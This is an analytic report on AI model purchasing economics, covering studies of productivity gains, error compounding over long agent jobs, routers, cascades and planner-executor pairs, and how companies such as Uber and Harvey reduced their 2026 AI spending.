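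The second study's evidence is less clear than its headline result, an 8% cut in time per task for each year of model progress. Merali treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the 8% mixes the benefit of a better model with the benefit of having one at all. Among people who had a model, ten times the compute reduced the time by about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 16% saving to a 6% increase. That result is consistent with both the translation study and no effect. On a 25-minute task, the range is from four minutes saved to nearly a minute and a half lost.

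Merali also reports that access to any model raised earnings per minute by 81%, before bonuses. But the average time fell by only 143 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. People who finish very quickly have a large effect on average earnings per minute, so a minority of participants may account for much of the gain.

When Merali had some of the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in compute. The best averaged more than 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.5. Surprisingly, people who used AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. Those with weak models improved on the model's draft, while those with the strongest models handed in worse work than the model produced alone.

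Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard, or that they edit a very good draft down towards their own level. Either way, a company could pay for a stronger model without its customers seeing better work. The company should compare the work its staff hand in, as well as the models' drafts. If the finished work is no better, the stronger model has to save enough time to justify its price, or the company has to change how its staff edit.

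The models in these studies are old. The largest in the translation study was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and the second study dates from December 2025. The strongest models released since then may help people in ways that neither study could detect. They may also widen the gap between what a model can do and what its user submits.

### Three shapes of value

Whether better output is worth more money depends on what the buyer does with it. Its value can stop rising once the work is good enough, as with notes that a colleague reads once and throws away. It can rise in proportion to accuracy, as with invoices, where each correct one saves a clerk the same few minutes. Or the work can be useless below some threshold, as with an answer key that teachers use to mark exams.

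The three circuit results show how much this matters. Each amount below is what a buyer has left after paying for 150 answers:

| Value to the buyer | 88% for $3 | 95% for $8 | 98% for $28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: $300 if at least 85% is right | $297 | $292 | $272 |
| Proportional: $2 per right answer | $261 | $277 | about $267 |
| Threshold: $300 if at least 97% is right, otherwise nothing | −$3 | −$8 | $272 |

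Each model is the best buy in one row. In the proportional case, going from 95% to 98% is worth the extra cost only when a right answer is worth more than about $4. The flat and threshold cases have the same reward and differ only in the standard.

Software changes often have to meet a threshold to be usable. FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to a solution that breaks even one of its blocking criteria, however good the rest is. Razavi-Bench gives partial credit, which suits a reader who can use a half-right explanation. Buyers whose work has a threshold should be wary of partial-credit benchmarks, because a model can score many points on them without producing anything usable.

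Merali's second experiment suggests that users can also be the reason extra capability adds little value. A grade of 5 doubled participants' pay, but using a stronger model didn't raise their grades. For them, a better draft was worth almost nothing beyond any time it saved.

### Small gaps over many steps

A one-point difference in accuracy can decide whether a long job succeeds. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of such jobs (0.99⁵⁰), while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36%.

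The longer job also costs more to run. If the stronger model costs five cents more per step, the break-even price of a failed job changes with length as follows:

| Steps | Finished at 99% per step | Finished at 98% per step | Extra fee | Break-even price of a failed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | $0.05 | $5 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | $0.50 | $6 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | $2.50 | $10 |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | $5.00 | $21 |
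| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% | $25.00 | $3,800 |

The break-even for a 50-step job is only twice as high as for one step, but redoing the whole job usually costs far more than twice as much as redoing one step. The stronger model is therefore much easier to justify on the 50-step job. At 500 steps, both models almost always fail, so there is no longer a case for the stronger one, and the buyer should break the job up or add checks.

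Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of job a model has a 50% chance of finishing, from 34 steps to 69 in this example. Real results can show the same effect. In the earlier tests of coding agents on chains of 20 requests, models completed between 38% and 67% of the chains on the first attempt. If the requests were independent, those results would correspond to success rates of 95.3% and 98.0% per request, a gap of less than three points.

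Compounding explains only part of the difficulty of long tasks. Reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. If longer tasks were the only difference between the versions, Astra's fall from 53.3% to 42.8% would imply that SWE-2 should fall from 50% to about 39%, but it fell to 23.9%. The scores aren't exact success rates, so this is only a rough check, but the new tasks seem to require something that SWE-2 lacks. This may be what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a thorough agent fixes both.

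A good objection to the multiplication is that agents detect and repair their own errors, as when an agent runs its code, sees it crash and fixes the mistake. If both models in the example repaired 80% of their wrong steps, they would finish 90% and 82% of the 50-step jobs, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 9.

But a stronger model may also be better at repairs. If it repaired 90% of its wrong steps and the weaker model repaired half, the stronger model would finish 95% of the jobs and the weaker one 61%, a wider gap than without repairs. The circuit questions give some evidence for this. Most models began by naming a familiar circuit, and the strongest then checked the individual transistors and corrected themselves. On one of the look-alike circuits, most of the failing models also identified the transistors correctly but didn't use that information to correct the name. This evidence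 comes from single answers, and often from suppliers' summaries of a model's reasoning, so it may not apply to agents with tools.

Tools can catch some mistakes that a weak model would miss. A failing test or an error message alerts any agent to a problem, which helps most when the weaker model can fix mistakes but rarely notices them. A buyer can read a sample of failed runs to see whether better tests would help. If most of the runs contain an error message that the agent ignored, the stronger model may be worth its price even with good tests. If the failures gave no warning, better tests may be the cheaper remedy.

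### Work that the experiments cover

In Merali's experiments, people used a chat window for translation, writing and analysis tasks of up to about an hour, and handed in the results themselves. Stronger models clearly saved time and improved grades in translation. For consulting, analysis and management, there is better evidence that using a model helps than that a stronger model helps more.

The second experiment also included tasks that Merali calls agentic, such as making slides or a project schedule. The gains on these tasks were small and could be due to chance. However, the models had no tools, so the participants had to do that work themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence about current agents, which can produce the files on their own.

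The fees for long agent jobs are much better known than the benefit to the people who supervise them. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports the average fee per coding task, excluding infrastructure, engineering and supervision. Ten minutes of a programmer's attention at $60 an hour costs $10, more than any fee per task Cognition listed for FrontierCode 1.1. A stronger agent that needs slightly less attention could easily be worth its price, but benchmark scores don't show how much attention an agent needs.

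An organisation could assign models to its own staff at random, as Merali did, and compare how long the work takes. With the same design and variation as the second experiment, it would need about 2,400 completed tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6% time saving, and fewer than 200 to detect a 20% saving.

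## Dividing work between cheap and expensive models

The comparisons so far assume that one model does all the work. An organisation can instead use several models and try to send each task to the cheapest one that can handle it. It can assign a model to each type of task, let a program choose a model for each request, have a cheap model try first, or have a strong model plan a job that a cheap one carries out.

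### One model for each type of task

For a fixed assignment, the organisation lists its types of work, such as tagging tickets, drafting replies and fixing code. It tests the candidate models on each type, and its software then always sends that type to the model with the lowest total expected cost. In the contact-centre tests by Laskar and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna were each better at some tasks, so a company could use both.

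This simple arrangement can capture most of the gain from using several models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from a benchmark that ran 20 small models on 15 sets of questions:

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each set of questions | 73.1% |
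| Perfect choice for each question | 91.6% |

The fourth row slightly overstates performance because its models were picked using the test results. Even so, a buyer who matched models to types of question would probably do about as well as the best router. The 20 models were similar in size, so these gains come from their different strengths, not their prices.

### Routers

A router reads each request and picks a model before any of them answers. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, showed how to train one on people's preferences. They used about 65,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Their router works in two steps:

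1. It estimates the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's answer.
2. It sends the request to the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise to the weak one. A higher threshold saves more money but lowers the average quality.

When choosing between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B, the routers more than halved the cost on some benchmarks with little loss of quality. In one example, a router closed half of the quality gap between the two models by sending 37% of requests to GPT-4, while random routing would have needed to send 50%.

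Later comparisons are less encouraging. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six routers against GPT-5, the best single model in its set of 13. At best, routing raised accuracy by 4%, or matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several routers couldn't match GPT-5 at any setting. A commercial router from OpenRouter scored 24.7% lower than GPT-5, although it chose from its own set of models, which the researchers couldn't change.

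Elaborate routers also do little better than simple ones. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. One of the simplest, k-nearest neighbours, came first or within 0.4 points of first on all five. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. An organisation that has graded models' answers to enough past requests can therefore build a competitive router this way, and should want strong evidence before paying for a more complicated one.

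All the routers scored at least 10 points below what a perfect choice of model would have scored. Lu and colleagues think this is because routers mostly learn which models are good in general. On hard requests, which few models answer correctly, the routers kept picking generally strong models even when a weaker one had the right answer. These requests accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

Some of the gap could be luck, since one of the nine models may guess right. To check, the researchers ran each model ten times per request and used the majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained. They also gave eight of the routers 13 times as much data, larger language encoders and more thorough training, but this added only 1.2 points on average. The wording of a request may not contain enough information to show which model will fail on it.

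### A router for tool calls

Switchcraft, the router that Agarwal and colleagues built for agents, chooses among eight models whenever an agent needs to make a tool call. Small errors in such calls can be expensive. In one of their examples, an extra zero turns an order for 150 shares into an order for 1,500. The router works as follows:

1. A small classifier estimates each model's probability of making the call correctly.
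2. If all eight models will probably fail, the router abstains and returns the request to the agent, which can ask the user for clarification.
3. Otherwise, it considers the models whose probability of success is above a threshold and picks the one with the lowest average measured cost.

| | Correct answers | Fees per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Switchcraft | 78.3% | $2,750 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.5% | $3,000 |
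| GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model | 75.6% | $6,620 |
| GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model | 67.8% | $290 |
| Perfect choice | 85.7% | $400 |

Switchcraft was more accurate than GPT-5.3-chat and cost 59% less. However, it abstained on 9% of requests, which count as wrong but cost nothing. If GPT-5.3-chat handled those requests at its average cost per request, the saving would fall to about 49%.

These results come from the same benchmarks that supplied the training data. On a benchmark held out of training, Switchcraft still matched the best single model at about a seventh of the cost, but nearest neighbours did equally well. Abstention almost stopped working, catching only 2.8% of the requests that every model failed, compared with 57% on the original benchmarks.

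### Cascades

A cascade has more information than a router because it sees an answer before it decides whether to pay for a stronger model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, brought this older idea from machine learning to large language models. One of their cascades read financial headlines and judged which way the price of gold was moving:

1. GPT-J, a small model, answers, and a separate scoring program rates the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.96, the cascade returns the answer.
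2. Otherwise J1-L, another small model, answers. The cascade returns this answer if its score is above 0.37.
3. Otherwise GPT-4 answers.

This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model was right on about 6% of all headlines. A cascade with a lower budget matched the best single model and cut the cost by 98%. Those savings depended on 2023 prices, when GPT-4's input tokens cost 150 times as much as GPT-J's.

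*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) gives the cost of a cascade with two models. If c₁ is the cheap model's cost per request, c₂ is the strong model's, and d is the share of requests that the cascade passes on, then:

> cost = c₁ + d × c₂

The error rate is more complicated. Zellinger and Thomson prove this formula for it:

> error rate = (1 − d) × e₁ + d × e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁)

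Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the cheap and strong models over all requests. D is 1 when the cascade passes a request on to the strong model and 0 when it doesn't. E₁ is 1 when the cheap model gets the request wrong, and E₂ is 1 when the strong model does. The first two terms give the error rate of a cascade that passes requests on at random.

The covariances, written Cov, measure how much more often two things happen together than they would by chance. Cov(D, E₁) is large when the cascade sends the strong model the requests that the cheap model gets wrong, which lowers the error rate. Cov(D, E₂) is large when the requests it sends are also hard for the strong model, which raises the error rate. A cheap model is therefore useful in a cascade if its confidence is low when its answer is wrong, especially on requests that the strong model would get right.

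### A cheap model, a strong model and a cascade

In the main example of break-even prices, the cheap model costs $0.10 per request and gets 8% wrong, and the strong model costs $1.00 and gets 5% wrong. A cascade of these two models tries the cheap one first and passes 25% of requests on to the strong one, including three quarters of those the cheap model got wrong. The strong model errs on 14% of the requests passed to it, because they are harder than average.

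Out of 1,000 requests, the cheap model gets 80 wrong. The cascade sends 250 requests to the strong model, including 60 of those 80, and keeps the cheap model's answers to the rest, 20 of which are wrong. The strong model gets 35 of its 250 requests wrong, so the cascade makes 55 errors in total, or 5.5%, and costs $0.10 + 0.25 × $1.00 = $0.35 per request.

The formula gives the same answer. Passing on a random 25% of requests would give an error rate of 7.25%. The cascade passes on more of the cheap model's errors than random selection would (6% of all requests instead of 2%), which lowers the error rate by 4 points. The strong model's errors raise it by 2.25 points, to 5.5%.

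These are the total expected costs per request:

| Price of error | Cheap model | Cascade | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.50 | $0.63 | $1.25 |
| $10 | $0.90 | $0.90 | $1.50 |
| $30 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| $100 | $8.10 | $5.85 | $6.00 |
| $130 | $10.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| $500 | $40.10 | $27.85 | $26.00 |

The cheap model is the best choice when a mistake costs less than $10, the cascade is best from $10 to $130, and the strong model is best above that. The cascade helps most at $30, where using either model alone costs the same in total and the cascade costs 20% less. At $130 and above, the strong model is worth using even for the requests that the cascade would leave to the cheap model, although it would remove only five of the 20 errors in them.

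If the cascade chose at random which requests to pass on, it would still cost $0.35, but its error rate would be 7.25%. Whatever dollar cost is assigned to an error, using one of the two models alone would have a lower total cost.

The price of error can also vary from one request to the next. *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?* (2026) considers what a mistake on a particular input would cost the business, as well as whether the cheap answer is likely to be wrong. Once the cheap model has answered, its fee is already spent. Passing the request on is then worthwhile if:

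> price of error × reduction in the chance of an error > c₂

If calling the strong model costs $1.00 and would reduce the chance of an error by five percentage points, it is worth calling when a mistake costs more than $20. The same confidence might therefore be high enough for a product description but too low for a refund.

### When the strong model alone is better

Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades on the hardest questions from MATH, the set of competition problems in their main experiment. Each cascade started with a model that doesn't reason at length (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.1 405B) and passed questions to Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, when confidence in the first answer was low. They measured confidence by asking the first model whether its answer was correct and using the probability it gave to "yes". They set the confidence thresholds on 250 questions and tested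 the cascades on another 250.

If delay cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally beat the cascades once a mistake cost more than $0.10. That threshold is low partly because Qwen3 cost less than a cent per question, so a cascade could save very little. If all the fees had been 100 times higher, with the same errors, the threshold would have been $10.

The cascades did better when delay had a price, because Qwen3 was much slower than their first models. The threshold rose to $10 when delay cost 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute.

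The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. Alone, the model made more errors than either of the other two. But it was much better at detecting its own errors, and its cascade beat Qwen3 in most of the scenarios, even when a mistake cost $10,000.

This exception deserves some caution. When a mistake costs $10,000 and delay costs nothing, saving a cent can't make up for extra errors, so the cascade must have been at least as accurate as Qwen3. At its usual error rate, Qwen3 would get about seven of the 250 test questions wrong, so one or two questions could have decided the result. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have made it look better at judging its own answers. Zellinger and Thomson think this effect was small, because the grader had the reference answers.

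*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) is more favourable to cascades. Bouchard tested eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of scoring confidence. At the same budget, two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points, so most buyers can stop at two.

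Bouchard assumes the buyer has a fixed budget, often too small to use the most accurate model for everything, whereas Zellinger and Thomson assume the buyer can spend more whenever doing so prevents enough costly mistakes. An organisation that can't raise its budget should give more weight to Bouchard's result, while one that could easily pay for the strong model should first check whether it needs a cascade.

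Bouchard also found that a confidence score can detect the cheap model's errors well and still be useless for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model. In a simulation on MATH, two kinds of score were equally good at separating the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones. Scores that reflected only the cheap model's own errors made the cascade 3.9 points more accurate than sending questions on at random. Scores that mostly reflected how hard a question was for every model made it 1.1 points less accurate than random, because the cascade sent on too many questions that the stronger models also got wrong.

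### Letting the cheap model decline

Paying for the strong model is a waste if a request is too hard for both models. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) therefore set two thresholds for the cheap model's confidence. The cascade returns the cheap model's answer if its confidence is above the upper threshold and passes the request to the strong model if it is between the two. If confidence is below the lower threshold, the cascade declines to answer, and a person can take over.

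Early abstention lets models before the last one in a cascade decline requests. Compared with cascades in which only the last model could decline, it reduced costs by an average of 13.0% and errors by 5.0% across six benchmarks, while declined requests rose by 4.1%. A combined measure of errors, cost and declined requests improved by only 2.2% on average, ranging from 2% worse to 7.3% better. Early abstention is most useful when the strong model is expensive and a person can handle declined requests fairly cheaply.

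### A strong planner with cheap executors

A long job can also use two models in different roles. Usually, a strong model reads the request and writes a plan, and a cheap model, called the executor, carries out the steps by calling tools and reading the results.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, found that the executor's typical cost per task was six times the planner's. The executor read about 200 times as many tokens as the planner wrote, mostly results from tools. A cheaper executor can therefore save much more than a cheaper planner. If one model did both jobs, at $1 for planning and $6 for execution, an executor at a tenth of the price would lower the total from $7.00 to $1.60, while a planner at a tenth of the price would lower it only to $6.10.

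In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.6 planned the work and Qwen3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, carried out the steps. On competition mathematics, the pair matched the best single-model team at a twelfth of the cost of using Opus for both roles. On a test of clinical record systems, the pair got 93.3% of tasks right at half the cost of using Opus for both roles. The Qwen costs assume rented chips that are busy for the whole run, so an organisation with idle chips would save less.

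A strong planner isn't always the right choice, though. On questions about financial documents, Jiang and colleagues tried all four combinations of a 4-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| Small planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Large planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

Here a small planner with a large executor was the best combination, and a large planner with a small executor was the worst. But on the clinical test, a larger planner added 29 points on average, while a larger executor added only 3. A buyer can test all four combinations on its own work before deciding where to use the expensive model.

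Results also depend on which model plans and which executes. On software tasks, GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax-M2.7 executing scored 44 points more than a mix of the two single-model teams at the same cost. With the roles swapped, the pair scored 8 points less than such a mix. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found that mixed pairs generally beat single-model pairs on web tasks too, and that the best plan format depended on the executor.

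Handing a plan from one model to another can cause failures. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that executors followed the plan's structure in only a minority of runs, and less often as plans grew longer. Having another model check the plan may prevent some failures. Jiang and colleagues had GLM-5.1 write the plan, GPT-5.4 check it and MiniMax-M2.7 carry it out. This combination completed 83.8% of a set of tool-use tasks at 3.9 cents each, while GPT-5.4 in all three roles completed 68.7% at 12.6 cents each. A checker helped most when it was better at planning than the model that wrote the plan.

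### Using effort settings in the same way

An organisation can get a similar effect from one model by varying its effort setting. It can fix a setting for each type of task, have a router choose the setting, or run every task at low effort and repeat those with doubtful results at high effort. It can also use high effort for planning and low effort for the individual steps.

A cascade could run every task on GPT-6 Astra at low effort, then repeat a quarter of them at max. At the costs and times Artificial Analysis measured, this would average $2.98 and about nine minutes per task, less than half the cost and time of running every task at max. Using one model also means staff deal with only one supplier and maintain one set of instructions.

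The number of errors this cascade would make depends on the same covariances as before. A model may repeat a low-effort mistake at high effort, particularly if it lacks a fact, so a different model might correct more errors. Zellinger and Thomson's experiment is the nearest evidence, but it used different models, with non-reasoning ones passing questions to a reasoning one. A buyer can run a sample of tasks at both settings and count how many of the low-effort errors disappear at high effort.

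### Signs of trouble in the logs

The logs should record the model, confidence score, token counts, cost and waiting time for each request. Sending a small random share of requests, perhaps 2%, to the strong model as well lets staff compare the two results.

Overconfidence is the most serious problem for a cascade, because the cascade keeps wrong answers that look safe. If the cascade in the worked example passed on only half of the cheap model's errors, and the strong model got 10% of the passed-on requests wrong, the error rate would rise to 6.5%. The cascade would then be the best buy only when a mistake cost between $17 and $43.

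This wouldn't show up in the bill, because the cascade would still pass on a quarter of requests. But the error rate among the answers it kept would rise from 2.7% to 5.3%, so staff who graded 300 of them would find about 16 errors instead of eight. Another sign would be that only 85% of a group of answers given with 95% confidence were right.

Calibration corrects such scores to match the measured success rate. *AutoRelAnnotator* (2026), which describes a cascade for judging search advertisements, calibrates scores separately for each class of answer. In Switchcraft, uncorrected scores and a standard threshold gave 73.3% correct answers, fewer than GPT-5.3-chat alone. Calibrating the scores and tuning the threshold raised this to 77.9% but more than doubled the cost.

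Switching models in the middle of a task loses the cached record, so the new model has to read everything at full price. In the logs, right after a switch, the cached share of input drops and the cost jumps. Switching can still be worthwhile. When Agarwal and colleagues replayed conversations with caching, staying with the current model for as long as it seemed likely to succeed cost 7.3% more than choosing a model afresh at each turn. Choosing only once, at the start, saved 19% but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Longer records make each switch more expensive, so an organisation should repeat this comparison on its own agents.

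Added delay is mainly a problem for cascades. Switchcraft's router takes at most about 17 milliseconds for 99% of requests. A cascade from Llama 3.1 405B to Qwen3, however, would take about 12 seconds when Llama answered the question itself and well over two minutes when it passed the question to Qwen3. The average wait can look fine even when some users wait longer than they would for the strong model alone. Their delays show up as a rise in the slowest tenth of waiting times, and nearly all of those requests will have gone to both models.

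Routers also become outdated as new models appear. Agarwal and colleagues have to retrain Switchcraft whenever its set of eight models changes. They found that GPT-6 Luna, which isn't in the set, would be the cheapest correct choice for 31.7% of their test requests. An outdated router's logs may look normal because they don't include models it can't choose. Staff can find the missed savings by running a sample of recent requests on each new model.

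Ong and colleagues report that their routers still worked with pairs of models they weren't trained on. That may be because a router with two options mainly has to separate easy requests from hard ones, while Switchcraft has to predict whether each of eight particular models will succeed.

A change in the work can also make a router unreliable. When this happens, its predicted success rates drift from the measured ones, or it suddenly abstains far less often even though failures continue. If nearly all requests go to one model, the organisation may be able to remove the router and call that model directly.

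Training and maintaining a router can cost more than it saves. Running about 99,000 requests on all eight models to train Switchcraft cost roughly $2,300, excluding staff time, and the router saves that much after about 600,000 requests. If an engineer spent 16 hours a quarter maintaining it, at $100 an hour, it would have to handle another 410,000 requests each quarter to cover the work. Maintenance outweighs the savings when the router saves less per month, compared with the best single model, than that month's maintenance costs. An organisation with less traffic would probably do better with a fixed assignment, which it can review whenever it tests new models.

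## How organisations have managed their AI bills

Early in 2026, many companies encouraged their staff to use as much AI as possible, but by summer some of them were limiting it. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026), a July report for the Associated Press, describes the rise and fall of "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as many tokens as possible on the assumption that more use creates more value.

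### From maximum use to spending caps

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that produce tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of them. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Amazon ranked employees by token use and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Both companies had dropped their leaderboards by June. That month, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use of AI.

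A consultant at Bain told O'Brien that token costs at many large clients had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 a month per developer, AI use by 20,000 developers cost $4 million a month, which no manager had planned for. Many companies also used Claude Opus, an expensive model, for everything, including emails.

Heavy use isn't necessarily wasteful, though. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report with data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks developers' work. The developers who used AI most were twice as productive as others, at ten times the cost. If fees rise from $150 to $1,500 a month for a developer who costs $16,000 a month to employ, an 8% rise in output pays for the increase. But developers who were already productive may use more AI, and a survey by another firm, Faros AI, found that bugs had increased along with output.

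Neither O'Brien nor Landymore reports any comparison of the quality of a company's work before and after it cut back.

### Uber's cap and its later savings

Uber is the best-documented case. By April it had spent its whole 2026 budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said higher AI spending was not yet linked to successful new features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*).

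Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), the original report, gives Uber's cap as $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool. Some later accounts, including Landymore's, describe it as a single cap per employee, but someone using two tools could spend $3,000 a month. Employees can exceed the cap with permission, American Bazaar reports. Willison (2026), in a blog post about the cap, pointed out that Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The overspending was therefore partly due to a bad forecast.

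In August, an Uber engineer described in detail what the company did next. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that weekly agent requests had grown 9.4-fold since February, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) gives the same two figures. Because the figures cover different periods, and spending rose overall between February and August, they don't show that Uber got nine times the use for the same money.

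Medisetty also tracked costs for a single model, which removes the effect of changing models. The cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak, and the cost per session fell by 52% from its peak in June. Measuring from a peak flatters the result, but the savings have plausible causes. Several of them involve removing waste, without moving to a weaker model:

- Uber now stores the record of an engineer's session in the supplier's cache for an hour instead of five minutes. Storing text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, compared with 1.25 times for five minutes, and rereading it costs a tenth. If an engineer takes one ten-minute break, the five-minute cache costs 2.5 times the input price, because the supplier has to store the record twice. The one-hour cache costs 2.1 times.
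- Descriptions of more than 100 available tools had added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to each request. Agents now look up a tool when they need it.
- Agents can run a short program that queries a database and waits for the result, so the model doesn't have to check repeatedly. Even for a query that returned a single row, this cut the tokens from 903 to 402.

Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company hadn't controlled costs by restricting access (Fortune, 2026). Uber's cap probably still limited some spending.

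Uber measured quality for at least one change of model. It tested models for automated code review on real software changes with known bugs and scored them on F1, which combines the share of a model's warnings that are correct with the share of the bugs it finds. Uber switched to a model that had a higher F1 and cost much less per review. Medisetty says quality held or improved more widely, but publishes a comparison of models only for code review. Uber also tracks how often engineers undo an agent's changes, which would be better evidence of quality in daily work, but the post gives no figures.

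### Moves to cheaper models

PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June. Executives said they had introduced caps, switched to older models and adopted open-weight ones. The summary mentions no test of quality before and after these changes.

The most dramatic case is Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Bloomberg reported it in September, and *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main figures. Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, when those costs were $1.50 for each dollar of revenue. In August it released its own model, Harvey Tenet, built by training the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 further on legal data. The margin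 then turned positive, but Harvey had also changed how it used AI in other ways, so the new model may explain only part of the recovery.

Harvey says Tenet beat Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 itself on a range of long legal tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, and neither claim shows whether the work Harvey's customers receive got better or worse.

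Building Tenet took two months on about 150 Nvidia chips, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. If each chip rented for $5 an hour, the computing would cost about $1.1 million, before wages and data. Only a company with a very large AI bill could recover that much by switching.

Other companies have made similar changes. Decagon sends 80% of its customer queries to its own models, and an AT&T vice president said open-source models handle about 40% of employees' AI queries. Neither company appears to have published a comparison of quality before and after the change.

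A bill can also jump without any change in use. *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t* (Murphy, 2026) describes Pylon, a software company whose annual Anthropic bill was on course to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million because passing 150 seats would move it from a plan that included usage to one that charged separately for tokens. Pylon has since introduced spending limits and approvals.

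### Why bills rose while prices fell

Medisetty breaks Uber's spending into six factors:

> total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one instruction from a person and everything the agent does in response. A request is one call to the model. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in several of them can easily outweigh a large price cut. Here is an invented company whose price per token halves in six months:

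| | February | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 400 | 2 times |
| Sessions per user each month | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Turns per session | 5 | 5 | None |
| Requests per turn | 4 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| Tokens per request | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 times |
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $1 | 0.5 times |
| Monthly bill | $3,200 | $24,000 | 7.5 times |

More use triples the bill, and longer agent runs multiply it by a further five. The longer runs raise the cost of a session from 80 cents to $2, even though each token costs half as much. If the company could get its agents back to four requests per turn, the bill would fall to $9,600 without anyone using AI less.

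The example assumes that the company takes the whole price cut. If it moved to a newer model at the old price of $2, the August bill would be $48,000. Many buyers seem to have made a similar choice, taking better models instead of lower bills. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through the OpenRouter service. Over 2025, the average price paid per token stayed about the same, while the median capability score of the models used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

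Buyers who always use a flagship model may have benefited little from falling prices. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halved in about 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and 1.55 years for the middle tier, but showed no clear trend for flagship models.

### What McKinsey advises finance chiefs to track

In September, two senior partners at the consulting firm McKinsey advised companies to stop judging agents by cost per token (Estrada 2026, *McKinsey*, in Fortune). One of them, Lari Hämäläinen, recommended tracking how much a task costs, how often the agent succeeds and how long a person takes to check the result. OpenAI's scorecard combines much the same information into a cost per correct result.

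Hämäläinen also gave a rule of thumb. If a person needs an hour to do a task and six minutes to check an agent's version, the agent can start to create value once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. The same calculation gave a minimum of 24% for the GDPval costs. Both figures leave out the model's fee. If the person's time costs $60 an hour, a $5 fee raises the minimum from 10% to 18%, and a fee of $26.54, which is what Claude Fable 5.2 costs per Intelligence Index task, raises it to 54%. The rule also assumes that the person catches every mistake.

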